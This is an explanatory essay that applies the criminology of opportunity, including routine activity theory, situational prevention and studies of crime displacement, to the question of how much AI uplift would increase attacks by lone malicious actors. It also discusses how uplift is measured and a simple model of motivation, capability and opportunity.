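# What the criminology of opportunity implies about AI uplift to lone malicious actors

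## What do criminologists mean by opportunity, and where does an offender's capability fit?

The criminology of opportunity explains crimes by the situations in which they happen as well as by the people who commit them. It developed in Britain and North America in the 1970s, mostly through research on everyday offences such as burglary, vandalism and car theft. Researchers have since applied it to fraud, organised crime and terrorism. Developers and governments now worry that an AI system could help a person acting alone carry out an attack that would otherwise have been too hard. The criminology of opportunity can be applied to the question of how many more attacks would follow if AI made would-be attackers more capable.

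How much AI uplift increases attacks by lone actors depends on what was stopping those attacks before. Instruction could enable an attack by someone who wants to do harm, has a target within reach and lacks only the know-how. It changes very little for someone who already has the know-how or will never act on the wish. It therefore helps to separate capability, motivation and opportunity. Capability is the knowledge, skill, tools and money that a person can bring to an attack. Motivation is the wish to do harm and the persistence to carry a plan through. Opportunity is a reachable target and obtainable means, with nobody placed to stop the attempt. Being able to buy a tool is part of opportunity, while owning it and knowing how to use it are part of capability, though the line is a little fuzzy. Criminologists have argued about opportunity for fifty years but have written much less about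 capability, the factor AI affects most directly.

### How crime can rise without more criminals

For much of the twentieth century, criminologists mainly asked why some people turn to crime and others do not. Clarke (2012), in *Opportunity makes the thief. Really?*, recalls that they paid little attention to the situations in which crimes occur. Edwin Sutherland, whom many regard as the father of criminology, wrote in 1947 that providing an opportunity was perhaps the least important thing a situation did. He later retracted this view, but the paper appeared only in a 1956 collection and hardly anybody noticed it. Ronald Clarke and three co-authors had not seen it when the British Home Office published their *Crime as Opportunity* in 1976, and even they did not go so far as to write that opportunity causes crime.

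Three years later the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson published the theory that is still the starting point for most of this research. They wanted to explain why official rates of burglary, robbery, assault, rape and homicide in the United States rose between 1947 and 1974. The rates rose fast in the 1960s even though schooling, incomes and employment were improving, which should have reduced crime if hardship caused it.

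In Cohen and Felson's routine activity theory, a crime happens only when a motivated offender and a suitable target meet where no capable guardian is present. After the Second World War, more married women went out to work and more adults lived outside a married couple, so more homes were empty during the day and more people spent their time among strangers. To measure this change, Cohen and Felson added the number of married women in the labour force to the number of households without a married couple, then divided by the total number of households. This index rose along with crime rates.

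In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) describe a guardian as anyone whose presence discourages a crime, often unintentionally, such as a neighbour, a doorman or a co-worker. It is rarely a police officer. Four properties determine how suitable a target is: value, inertia (its weight), visibility and access. Inertia fell in the 1960s, as transistors and plastics filled homes with lightweight goods that were easy to steal. Felson and Clarke report that the best predictor of a year's burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set sold that year.

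Opportunities for crime can increase without any change in people's character. If a town has fifty would-be burglars and each walks past ten houses on a weekday, two of them empty, there are a hundred encounters a day between a would-be burglar and an empty house. If four of the ten are empty, the same fifty people have two hundred such encounters.

The historical account is plausible but not conclusive. Women's employment, portable electronics and crime all rose over the same decades, but so did many other things, so a national trend cannot establish which changes caused which. Studies of deliberate efforts to remove an opportunity are better evidence that opportunity causes crime. The statistical doubt does not affect the logical point that the number of crimes is not a measure of how many criminals there are.

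"Opportunity" is also hard to define, and Clarke admits that the task once looked overwhelming. The opportunities for bank robbery are very different from those for rape. Even a single burglary can involve opportunities at several levels: most people in the country work away from home, the flats on a housing estate have coin-fed fuel meters, and a particular door has a bad lock. So the statement "AI creates opportunities for crime" means little until someone specifies the crime and the level.

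### What the offender decides, and who can interrupt

Routine activity theory explains how offenders and targets come together, but not how the offender then decides what to do. In the 1980s, Clarke and Derek Cornish addressed this with the rational choice perspective, in which people offend when the reward they expect seems worth the effort and the risk. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, treat reasoning as a way to satisfy desires the offender already has. They separate the long series of choices by which a person becomes ready to offend from the decisions about a particular crime. Their preventive work concentrates on the particular crime, so it takes motivation as given. They describe this as a pragmatic simplification that is good enough for practical measures.

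Richard Wortley, a critic from within the field, thought the simplification left out half the problem. He argued that situations can also create the wish to offend, as when friends are stealing, a boss orders an employee to falsify the accounts, or a hot, crowded room leads to a fight. Whether the newly motivated person goes ahead then depends on opportunity. Cornish and Clarke accepted that such triggers exist and are worth controlling, but doubted that they explain most crime, because they thought most offenders arrive already motivated.

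The disagreement hardly matters for bicycle theft, because any large town has plenty of people willing to steal a bicycle. But very few people want to commit mass violence, so the shortage of motivated people may itself keep the number of attacks low. Anyone applying these theories to such attacks has to add motivation back as a variable.

Both theories also treat a crime as a single moment. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention*, Cornish (1994) instead described crime as a process, borrowing the idea of a script from cognitive science. Psychologists use the word for a routine that people follow without thinking, such as sitting down, ordering, eating and paying in a restaurant. A crime script is the sequence of steps a type of crime requires, from preparation to aftermath. A car thief who steals for profit has to choose a car, take it, get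 it away and find a buyer, and can fail at any of these steps. In *Rewriting the Script*, Ekblom and Gill (2015) argued that the borrowed concept was rather unclear and too narrow for the research now based on it, and they wanted to repair it. Each step in a script has its own requirements, so help with one leaves the others as hard as they were, and a thief who cannot get the car gains nothing from an AI system that can write the advertisement to sell it.

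Clarke thinks crime scripts have shown that situational prevention can potentially be applied to every form of crime, however determined the offender, and his examples include work on suicide bombing. That is a large claim, since stopping a bombing is much harder than writing out its steps.

The remaining piece concerns the people who can step in. Eck (2003), in *Police Problems*, set out the version that police analysts now use, a triangle inside another triangle. The inner one has the offender, the target and the place. On the outer one, each of these has its own controller:

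- A handler restrains the offender, as a parent or a close friend may do.
- A guardian protects the target.
- A place manager regulates conduct at the location, as a shopkeeper or a lifeguard does.

A crime becomes highly likely when an offender and a target are at the same place at the same time and no controller is nearby. In Eck's scheme, the offender, target and place are all necessary for a crime, and an effective controller is sufficient to prevent it. Since offenders and targets often meet without incident, Eck explains crime mainly by the failure of controllers, who may never learn of the trouble, choose not to act, or act without effect. For most purposes it is convenient to use "guardian" for any person or system whose presence or attention can prevent a crime, including handlers and managers, and to name the handler separately when people close to the offender matter.

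Eck made two further points that bear on attacks by individuals. First, some offenders, such as the writer of a destructive computer virus or the sender of a series of mail bombs, never come near their targets. They work through a system, which then takes the role of the place and raises the question of who manages it. Second, success encourages an offender to try again, but each incident also alerts the controllers, who tighten their controls. A crime problem lasts when this response has broken down. Such feedback depends on repeated offences, and many people who commit a mass attack do it only once. The controllers around them have to learn from other people's cases, and Eck acknowledges that the model leaves this kind of learning out.

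### The five families of prevention

Situational crime prevention means preventing a specific kind of crime by changing the situations in which it happens rather than the offenders. Its practitioners sort their methods into five families, each with five techniques. A one-page chart, *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention*, gives everyday examples of each.

| Family | What the offender meets | Everyday examples |
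|---|---|---|
| Raise effort | The crime takes more work | Steering column locks, entry phones |
| Raise risk | Somebody is likelier to notice | Signs that a home is occupied, neighbourhood watch |
| Reduce rewards | There is less to gain, or it is harder to find | Unmarked bullion trucks, off-street parking |
| Reduce provocations | Fewer things stir up anger or stress | Efficient queues, soothing music |
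| Remove excuses | The rule is plain, so "I didn't know" fails | Rental agreements, hotel registration |

The families of techniques that deal with effort, risk and reward come straight from the rational choice perspective. Felson and Clarke's 1998 list had sixteen techniques, grouped into these three families and a fourth, removing excuses. In 2003, Cornish and Clarke enlarged the scheme to meet some of Wortley's objections, adding a fifth family, reducing provocations.

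An offender's skill does not weaken all five kinds of measure equally. A thief who learns to defeat a steering lock needs less effort to steal the car, and working quickly also lowers the risk of being caught. But that skill does not make an empty truck worth robbing or affect whether a slow queue makes people angry. To the extent that AI supplies skill, we would expect it to first weaken the measures that rely on difficulty.

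### Where skill went missing

Neither of Eck's triangles has a corner for what the offender knows how to do, and the original 1979 theory has no separate element for it either. Other terms include skill implicitly. "Offender" covers part of it, since a person with no chance of succeeding is hardly a likely offender. "Suitable target" covers another part, because Felson and Clarke want all four properties of a target judged from the offender's viewpoint. One of those properties is inertia, and a television is easier to move for a strong thief with a van than for a weak one on foot. Felson and Clarke also argue that opportunity is a necessary condition of every crime because nobody can commit one without overcoming its physical requirements. That is true, but it takes both a requirement that somebody could overcome and a person able to overcome it.

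Leaving out offenders' skill did little harm when theorists were explaining shoplifting. Most adults can put a bottle in a coat pocket, so differences in skill explain little of the variation in shoplifting. The omission is serious for crimes that only a few people know how to commit.

In *Going equipped*, Ekblom and Tilley (2000) argued that offenders can exploit a potential opportunity only if they have the resources to do so. Whether a situation is an opportunity therefore depends on the offender. Older criminology had considered resources chiefly to explain motives, as when poverty gives a person a reason to steal. Ekblom and Tilley wanted researchers to study what resources offenders need for a crime, who has them, and how social and technical change spreads them. AI that can tutor almost anyone with a phone in almost any subject, at low cost, is a large change of this kind.

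Paul Ekblom had been working on a fuller framework since the early 1990s, after trying to classify several thousand local prevention schemes. Ekblom (2008), in *Conjunction of Criminal Opportunity*, lists eleven immediate causes of a criminal event, six on the offender's side and five in the situation. The list separates "resources for committing crime" from the long-term disposition to offend, the short-term readiness to offend and the decision at the scene. These resources include skills, inside knowledge, familiar methods, tools, weapons, transport and a trusted network of collaborators. The corresponding preventive principle is to restrict them, including know-how.

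Ekblom also counts the ability to overcome moral inhibitions as a resource, but this fits better with motivation, since losing a scruple makes a person more willing to offend, not more skilled. The framework also has a category for "crime promoters", people who deliberately, carelessly or unknowingly make a crime more likely, for instance by supplying tools or information. An AI system fits most easily among the resources. Depending on its precautions, the company that runs it could be a careless promoter or, if it watches for misuse and steps in, a preventer.

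Suppose a woman takes an evening class in lock-picking because she likes puzzles. Her street has ten sheds with cheap padlocks, and nobody is about in the afternoon. She can now open any of the sheds in a minute, which she could not do before, although the sheds, padlocks and neighbours have not changed. The class has increased her capability, and so changed who can use an existing situation. It has not led to any burglaries, because she does not want anything in the sheds. If she had wanted to break in, the effect of the class would have depended on whether she already owned bolt cutters. If she did, the class would mainly have let her break in more quietly.

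On Ekblom and Tilley's view, AI creates opportunity primarily by making offenders more capable. It can also alter targets and guardians, for example when a company puts an AI agent in charge of its accounts or sets one to watch for intruders, but the worry about lone attackers is mostly about their capability. Felson and Clarke observed that a shop that makes stealing easy draws in more thieves and also lets each thief steal more efficiently. Greater capability could likewise lead more people to attack, or increase the harm from attacks that would have happened anyway. A count of attacks would miss that added harm.

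### Uplift is a comparison

Researchers define AI's contribution as a difference because offenders can also use other tools, such as bolt cutters. Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that a person gains from an AI system, compared with the counterfactual in which the same person has only the other available tools. A chatbot that recites dangerous facts from a library book may give no uplift to someone who can borrow the book.

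Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, turn this into a measurement. They recommend experiments with at least three arms: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the AI system working by itself, and people working with the AI system. The uplift ratio divides the performance of people with AI (HAI) by the performance of people without it (H):

$$U = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\text{H}}$$

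A ratio of 1 means that the system added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means that people did five times as well with it as without it. The AI-only arm shows whether the person contributed anything or only passed on the machine's output. If people cannot do the task without AI, their score, H, is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag", a sign that the system may have turned someone incapable into a real threat.

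The ratio makes very different tasks comparable, but it doesn't show how often people succeed. If AI raises the success rate from 4 percent to 20 percent, U is 5. U is also 5 if AI raises the rate from 0.1 percent to 0.5 percent, yet the first gain is sixteen extra successes per hundred attempts and the second is four per thousand. U is infinite when nobody succeeds without AI, but in a small trial that may just be bad luck. The result also depends on what counts as an ordinary tool. Once people can download a capable open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anybody can run without the developer's supervision, a new system measured against that baseline will show less uplift than the same system measured against a search engine, even though its users are just as capable.

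Most importantly, U describes people who are already working on a task. The experimenter supplies the motivation and opportunity by recruiting them, giving them the problem and making sure that nobody interrupts. A U of 5 therefore does not predict five times as many attacks, just as the success of the lock-picking class does not predict the number of burglaries.

### Who counts as a lone actor

A lone actor is a person who plans and carries out an attack without direction from a group. Direction is hard to define because many people who attack alone have read a movement's propaganda or talked with its members online, and some have been encouraged by an organisation that gave them no orders. Some datasets include only people who acted entirely by themselves, while others include pairs and trios. Datasets also differ on how much contact with a group disqualifies a case. Two counts of "lone-actor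 attacks" for the same country and decade can therefore differ without either being wrong.

When studying capability, it is better to count pairs and trios separately from single attackers wherever the data allow, because combining them obscures the differences most relevant to the question. Two people can pool money and skills and keep each other motivated, but either might reveal the plan. In Ekblom's terms, a single attacker lacks one of the listed resources, the trusted network of collaborators. An AI system might supply some of what collaborators know, but it cannot do their physical work.

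## Does closing off opportunities prevent crime or only move it?

Early critics of situational crime prevention expected displacement, in which closing off one opportunity shifts crime to another place, time, target, method or tool. A burglar who finds new locks on one street, for example, can walk to the next. Closing off opportunities reduces total crime if opportunity is one of its causes, but only moves crime around if opportunity determines just where and when people offend. The same disagreement comes up over AI, where some people predict displacement by saying that a would-be attacker refused by a chatbot would have found another way.

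In the 1976 Home Office report *Crime As Opportunity*, Mayhew, Clarke and colleagues made the prediction easier to test by distinguishing two kinds of displacement. In specific displacement, the offender keeps committing the same kind of crime, as when burglars faced with alarms learn to defeat them or pick houses without them. In general displacement, the offender moves to a markedly different crime, such as bank robbery. They expected some specific displacement but little general displacement, because bank robbery needs a team, carries greater risks and serves different purposes. They doubted that there is "a floating body of people with anti-social tendencies" who will commit some crime whatever happens.

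Clarke accepts that findings that little crime is displaced strictly show only that prevention works, not that opportunity causes crime. But these findings are evidence against the idea that opportunity determines only when and where a crime happens.

### Gas and motorcycle helmets

Some of the most striking evidence comes from suicide, which most people attribute to strong inner motives. In the 1950s, domestic gas in England and Wales contained poisonous carbon monoxide and accounted for half of all suicides. The gas industry then changed its manufacturing process to save money, and later switched to natural gas from the North Sea, which contains no carbon monoxide. Neither change was meant to prevent suicide. Clarke's figures are below, with deaths by other means calculated by subtraction.

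| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 5,298 | 2,637 | 2,661 |
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |
| 1977 | 3,944 | 8 | 3,936 |

Suicides fell by 26 percent between 1958 and 1977, not by 35 percent as Clarke writes. His figure fits the fall from the 1963 peak to the 1975 low.

The choice of years matters even more for displacement. From 1958 to 1977, suicides by other means rose by 1,275, almost half as much as gas suicides fell. From 1963 to 1975, they rose by only 324, about a seventh of the fall in gas suicides. But 685 of the 1,275 had already occurred by 1963, when gas suicides had fallen by just 269, so most of that early increase cannot have come from people switching from gas.

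*The coal gas story* (Kreitman, 1976) found that gas suicides fell in both sexes and every age group as carbon monoxide disappeared from domestic gas. Suicides by other means generally increased, markedly so in some groups. That could be displacement, or a separate trend that would have happened anyway. Kreitman and Platt, in *Suicide, unemployment, and domestic gas detoxification in Britain*, later favoured a separate trend, because suicides by other means tracked unemployment between 1955 and 1980 (correlation 0.88). This is suggestive, but many things that rise over the same decades will correlate, and Kreitman and Platt thought the link was probably largely indirect.

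Total suicides fell less clearly in Scotland and the Netherlands after the gas there became safe. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity: a Note on Domestic Gas Suicide in Britain and the Netherlands*, concluded that an unrelated rise in other forms of suicide had hidden the benefit. They may be right, but the same rise could also be displacement, with people switching from gas to other methods. England and Wales provide better evidence of prevention. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, point out that the annual number of suicides there fell by about two thousand between 1963 and 1975, while suicides kept rising in most other European countries.

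Some people may also have switched to another method and survived. Mayhew and colleagues mention this possibility for Birmingham, where the suicide rate fell by 45 percent between 1963 and 1969 and hospitals were getting better at resuscitation. If so, some displacement occurred but fewer people died, because the substitute method was less deadly.

The motive is less ambiguous in a case from West Germany, which began to require motorcyclists to wear helmets in 1980 and enforced the law more strictly over time. A person who steals a motorcycle on impulse seldom has a helmet to hand, and a rider without one now stood out. Motorcycle thefts fell by 65 percent, from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986. Thieves who only wanted to get home could have taken a car or a bicycle instead, but by 1986 car thefts were only about 6,000 above their 1980 level and bicycle thefts were 57,000 below it. Car thefts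 had risen by about 18,000 between 1980 and 1983, which might have suggested at the time that half of the missing motorcycle thefts had turned into car thefts. Over the next three years, however, car thefts fell while motorcycle thefts fell by another 64,000.

### Steering locks, old cars and mopeds

Displacement is easy to find when a close substitute is nearby. From 1971, under a voluntary agreement between the Home Office and the motor industry, all new cars sold in Britain had a steering column lock, while older cars were left unchanged. Mayhew and colleagues compared samples of cars stolen in London before and after the change. Cars up to three years old made up 20.9 percent of the thefts in 1969 and 5.1 percent in 1973. The agreement did not cover motorcycles or commercial vehicles, and new models' share of those thefts rose slightly, so thieves had not just lost interest in new vehicles.

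The risk of theft nearly doubled for older cars, and vehicle thefts nationally were 42 percent higher in 1973 than in 1969, according to Webb (1994), in *Steering Column Locks and Motor Vehicle Theft*. Mayhew and colleagues thought the locks had probably sent some thieves to easier targets. They also noticed that Britain had fewer cars without steering locks in 1974 than in 1961, yet car theft was 160 percent higher. This is hard to explain with a simple theory of opportunity. The supply of easy targets affected which cars thieves took, but something else was increasing the number of thefts.

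A decade earlier, West Germany had required a lock on every car and on all but the slowest motorcycles, old or new, by the middle of 1962. Webb corrected the before-and-after comparison and found that thefts of all motor vehicles together fell by 20 percent. The 1976 report had given a 62 percent fall in car theft between 1960 and 1963, mostly because the police figures included motorcycles before 1963 but not from 1963 on. Nobody knows the immediate effect on cars alone, because the police did not count them separately until 1963.

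The corrected German result is still better than the British one. Thefts per registered vehicle fell for six years, and the rate for cars kept falling through the 1970s. But thefts of mopeds and motorcycles grew, and by 1980 they made up 70 percent of all vehicle thefts. The law exempted the slowest mopeds, and the locks on the others were probably easier to break. Webb interpreted this as thieves switching from cars. When the helmet law then cut motorcycle theft, the thieves did not go back to cars, and Webb thought a generation of young people might have lost the habit of stealing them.

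Webb also found signs that steering locks stopped some kinds of thief more than others. In Britain, the proportion of stolen cars that owners never got back rose over the years. Joyriders abandon the cars they steal, while professionals sell them or break them up for parts, so the rise suggests that the locks deterred joyriders more than professionals. Insurance fraud may account for some of the rise. If Webb's reading is right, how much a barrier prevents depends on how determined the offenders are, which is a reason for caution in applying these results to people who have spent months planning a murder.

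### How often crime moves

Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention that allowed some check for displacement. These yielded 574 observations, since one evaluation might check for displacement to other streets, times of day and offences. Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26 percent of the observations. In 27 percent they found the opposite, called diffusion of benefits, in which crime also fell beyond the places or targets that the measure was meant to protect. Clarke reports no displacement in 68 of the 102 studies and only partial displacement in the rest.

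Liverpool put 3,178 lockable gates across the alleys behind terraced houses. By Clarke's account, the gates saved £1.86 in burglary costs for every pound spent on them in the first year. Clarke also reports that burglary fell in nearby streets without gates, which is an example of diffusion. Burglars may not have known exactly where the gated area ended, or may have stopped bothering with that part of town.

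The 26 percent is the share of checks that found any displacement, not the share of prevented crimes that happened elsewhere. A check counts the same whether two burglaries moved or two hundred did. Only 13 of the studies let Guerette and Bowers compare the amount of crime prevented with the amount that moved to other places, and in those the displaced crime tended to be the smaller amount. *Appendix A*, a note on the same data from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, explains that two reviewers recorded whether each result was "consistent with" displacement or diffusion, and it advises readers to use the numbers as a general guide. Later reviews, including one of measures that covered larger areas, have also found displacement to be the exception.

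Evaluators usually look for displaced crime where they can measure it, nearby and in the same police records, so they will probably miss a burglar who takes up benefit fraud or moves to another city. More studies of the same kind will not fix this. Still, if most offenders simply carried on in the next street, 102 evaluations should have found it far more often than they did, so the claim that crime always moves is wrong for ordinary crime.

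### Do committed attackers find another way?

Political attackers might switch crimes more readily than burglars. Mayhew and colleagues expected burglars not to turn to bank robbery because the two crimes serve different ends. But a hijacking, a kidnapping and an assassination may all serve someone who wants to frighten a government or publicise a cause, so closing off one leaves the others available.

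Airline hijacking offers the best data on this. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, collected 1,101 attempts from 1931 to 2003 and analysed 826 of them, all before 1986, in detail. They estimated how the rate of new attempts changed when governments brought in new measures. Leaving out the other factors they controlled for, the model is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\,e^{\beta x}$$

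Here $h(t)$ is the rate at which the next attempt arrives, $h_0(t)$ is a baseline rate, and $x$ is 1 if the measure is in force and 0 otherwise. The measure multiplies the rate by $e^{\beta}$, so a negative $\beta$ means attempts come further apart.

Within about a month in early 1973, the United States installed metal detectors in its airports, stationed police at passenger checkpoints and agreed with Cuba that each country would return or prosecute hijackers. Because the measures came so close together, Dugan and colleagues had to estimate their combined effect. The rate of attempts by hijackers without terrorist aims fell by 63 percent ($\beta = -0.996$, $e^{\beta} \approx 0.37$). The estimated fall for terrorists was 47 percent ($\beta = -0.644$), but this estimate was too imprecise to be statistically distinguishable from zero.

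Dugan and colleagues summarise this as a reduction in non-terrorist hijackings and no impact on terrorist ones, a sharper contrast than their figures support. The analysis included only 123 terrorist hijackings, and the estimate for them, with a standard error of 0.41, is compatible with anything from a fall of about 76 percent to a rise of about 17 percent. The difference between the two groups was not significant either, and Dugan and colleagues concede in the text that it gives only weak support to the idea that terrorists respond less.

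Terrorists may have been less affected mainly because they boarded their planes outside the United States, which could explain the gap just as well as commitment does. Only five of the terrorist hijackings began in the United States, where the 1973 measures came first. Other countries introduced metal detectors later and at different times. For all hijackings that began outside the United States, whatever the motive, $\beta$ was −0.653, almost the same as for terrorist hijackings.

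The official data also count an attempt only if the hijacker gets past the security gates. Some of the fall may therefore reflect people whom guards stopped at the checkpoint, as well as people who gave up the idea at home, though in both cases the hijacking did not happen. Dugan and colleagues mention an earlier estimate by the economist William Landes that, without mandatory screening and a higher chance of arrest, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976 than the 11 that took place.

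Counting hijackings alone cannot show what would-be hijackers did instead, so Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, studied several types of transnational terrorist attack together, using quarterly data from 1968 to 1988. Their statistical method let the number of attacks of each type depend on the earlier numbers of every other type, so it could detect a fall in one type alongside a rise in another. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and incidents involving diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges increased. After governments fortified their embassies, sieges became less common and, in the long run, assassinations became more common.

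This is evidence of general displacement, in the 1976 report's terms, among committed attackers. It doesn't show that the total harm stayed the same. An assassination usually kills fewer people than the destruction of a full airliner would, but it is more likely to kill someone than a hijacking that ends in negotiation. Whether the shift reduced harm depends on what the hijackers would have done with the planes.

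It is also unclear how far the result applies to people acting alone. Organisations carried out most transnational terrorism in those decades. They had money and members with different skills, and could try something else after a plan failed. A lone actor may have only one workable plan and little chance to develop another. But a lone actor also answers to nobody about the choice of target or weapon, and so may accept a crude substitute. Studying how attackers have chosen their weapons gives better evidence on this than arguing about what they could have chosen.

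The wider research on counter-terrorism doesn't settle the question. A review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of counter-terrorism measures, and some of the measures evaluated may have made things worse. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates prevention programmes, rates airport security screening "Promising" for reducing hijackings, but the rating doesn't cover whether other attacks replaced them.

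In *Outsmarting the Terrorists* (2006), Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman applied situational prevention to terrorism in full. They divided the opportunity for terrorism into four "pillars": targets, weapons, tools and the conditions that make an attack easier. Freilich, Gruenewald and Mandala (2019), in *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, reviewed more than 60 works from the first ten years of research that followed. They found much support for the approach, but the studies' methods varied too much to combine the results into an overall estimate of its effect.

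Freilich and colleagues found that researchers had trouble testing the tools pillar, which is where an AI system most naturally belongs. They also wanted more work on displacement and on the related process of adaptation, in which attackers adjust to a new obstacle. So the literature offers a good deal of support for protecting targets, but much less for the idea that restricting a general-purpose tool prevents attacks.

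Freilich and colleagues explain that supporters of situational prevention would rather protect targets than pursue individuals because they expect an effectively unlimited supply of potential terrorists. That assumption may be sensible for a large insurgency that can replace its losses, but it doesn't fit a country where a handful of people a year attempt a mass attack alone. If the supply is small, each person put off by an obstacle matters more, and so does each person who gains a new ability.

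*Investigating the Applicability of Situational Crime Prevention to the Public Mass Violence Context* extends the same four pillars to mass violence in public places, including attacks with no political motive. It argues for using the approach both to prevent attacks and to reduce the harm of those that still occur, but does not test it. Including harm reduction is useful because an obstacle that only pushes an attacker towards a less deadly method still does some good.

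### What happens when someone adds a means

Nearly all of this evidence comes from taking an opportunity away, whereas AI uplift gives people a means they did not have. If removing an easy method prevents deaths, supplying one will surely cause them in some cases, but not necessarily in all. For example, more people would probably have died if the gas industry had put the carbon monoxide back.

But researchers can know less beforehand about the effect of adding an opportunity than about the effect of removing one. People are already using an existing opportunity, so researchers can count their crimes before it is removed. If a method accounts for two thousand crimes a year, removing it can prevent at most two thousand a year by that method. A new method has no such limit, though people may not use it at all. Its effect depends on how many people want to commit the crime but have not been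 able to, which nobody has counted.

Displacement also happens when a new method of crime appears. Some of the people who take it up will be new offenders, and others will have switched from an old method. Suppose offenders use a new technique in a hundred crimes in its first year. If seventy of them would otherwise have committed a similar crime by an older method, the technique has added thirty crimes, although a list of cases involving it would include all hundred.

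Clarke does claim that the more opportunities for crime there are, the more crime there will be, and that plentiful easy opportunities can draw in people with no previous inclination to offend. He says that these claims fit the available evidence but that the evidence needs strengthening. He offers doubters a thought experiment from Nick Tilley and Gloria Laycock, in which a society abandons locks, ticket checks, baggage screening and all other such controls. Hardly anyone would expect crime to stay the same. The thought experiment is persuasive about fare-dodging and theft, but less so about mass violence.

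In the mid-1980s the homicide rate in the United States was eight times that of England and Wales, although the rates of most other crimes were similar. Clarke attributes the difference to gun homicides, particularly with handguns, and so to the much higher level of gun ownership in the United States. This fits the view that making another means of killing available leads to more deaths. However, the two countries differ in many other ways, and nobody observed what happened as guns became more common.

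Successful hijackings can also inspire imitation. Holden's 1986 study of American hijackings from 1968 to 1972, as described by Dugan and colleagues, found that each successful hijacking for money led to two more attempts on average, typically within a couple of months, while failed hijackings led to none. At that rate, the number of attempts keeps growing if more than half succeed and shrinks if fewer do. An increase in offenders' skill could therefore raise the number of attempts as well as the share that succeed. Dugan and colleagues confirmed over a longer period that clusters of successes lead to more hijackings, but they found no sign of this among the terrorist cases.

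Mobile phone cloning is the clearest example of a new means. *Controlling Cell Phone Fraud in the US* (Clarke, Kemper and Wyckoff, 2001) describes how American criminals in the 1990s discovered how to make one phone pass for another, so that somebody else paid for the calls. At its peak in the mid-1990s, cloning cost phone companies as much as $800 million a year. The technique worked on phones already in use, and plenty of people were willing to exploit it. There is no reason to think that Americans had become more dishonest. The companies then changed their systems, and by the end of the decade cloning had almost disappeared.

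Clarke reports no evidence that the fraudsters moved to the next most common fraud, which was opening an account under a false identity. But Gregson (1997), in *Subscription Fraud Comes Full Circle in Crime Game*, reported from a trade conference where speakers treated false-identity fraud as the successor to cloning. A fraud manager at BellSouth Cellular said the industry had started out with false-identity fraud, until criminals found cloning easier, and now had it back. RCR Wireless (1999) later quoted an industry representative who declared cloning defeated, and another person who compared fighting fraud to table tennis.

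If the fraud manager was right, some of the people who used cloning had come from an older fraud and returned to it when cloning ended, so cloning's $800 million overstates the losses that the new technique added. Total losses probably still fell a long way afterwards. The industry later put its losses from false-identity fraud at more than $150 million a year. Even if former cloners had caused all of those losses, they would be less than a fifth of what cloning cost at its peak.

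Phone cloning is therefore decent evidence that a new technique can quickly produce a great deal of crime without any change in motivation. But cloning had an enormous number of potential customers, since almost everyone with a phone would like to pay less for calls, and a person could do it repeatedly at little risk. A technique for mass murder might have very few users even if it became just as widely available.

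## What would it mean for capability, motivation or opportunity to be the binding constraint?

Capability was the binding constraint on phone cloning, meaning that relaxing it would have raised the number or harm of attacks more than relaxing any other factor.

Economists ask the same kind of question about what holds back growth in poor countries. *Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) proposed a method for answering it. As *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) describes the method, economists estimate how much growth would follow from removing each obstacle, and the most binding obstacle is the one whose removal would add the most. A shortage of skills is therefore binding only relative to other obstacles, and economists cannot diagnose it by studying skills alone.

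If millions of people use capable chatbots and attacks do not increase, either capability was not the constraint or the chatbots have not made would-be attackers more capable. Evidence on schooling and income is ambiguous in the same way. Average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010, but on average incomes did not catch up with those of rich countries. Ghana expanded its schools a great deal and its income per head stagnated, while Thailand expanded them less and grew very fast. Perhaps something other than skill was holding Ghana back, or perhaps the schools had not produced much skill. In six of the ten developing countries in a study that Santos and Hani cite, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences unaided.

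### Multiplying the factors

The simplest model of attacks by lone actors multiplies three numbers:

$$A = M \times c \times o$$

The number of attacks per year is $A = M \times c \times o$, where $M is the number of people who intend an attack, $c$ is the share of them who can carry it out, and $o$ is the share of those able people who get through. If 200 people intend an attack, 10 percent are able and half of those get through, there are ten attacks a year. $M$, $c$ and $o$ correspond roughly to motivation, capability and opportunity. The fit is loose for $o$, because some able people fail to get through only because they lose heart, which is a matter of motivation.

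Intelligence analysts have long used a shorter version, in which threat equals capability times intent, so there is no threat if either is zero. *The origin of threat assessment* (Greenhough) traces this formula to J. David Singer's 1958 paper on Cold War disarmament, which was about how threatening states appear to each other. The formula leaves out opportunity, which matters more for a person who has to get past a guard than for a state with missiles. *Terrorism Net Assessment* (Kelly, Gompert and Sudkamp, 2023) adds "access" to intent and capabilities, and covers small cells and individuals as well as large groups. Published models of AI risk, such as *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), use similar factors and add the damage from each successful attack.

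In a product, a 1 percent rise in any factor raises the total by 1 percent. With 202 people instead of 200, or 10.1 percent able instead of 10, the ten attacks become 10.1. No factor therefore matters most in general, but the factors differ in how far each can still rise. Since $c$ is a share and cannot exceed 1, greater capability can multiply attacks by at most $1/c$. If 80 percent of the people with intent are already able, perfect instruction for all of them adds at most 25 percent. If only 2 percent are able, it could multiply attacks by up to fifty. Likewise, greater opportunity can multiply attacks by at most $1/o$. The number of people with intent is limited only by the size of the population, but an AI system that only gives instruction may not change it at all.

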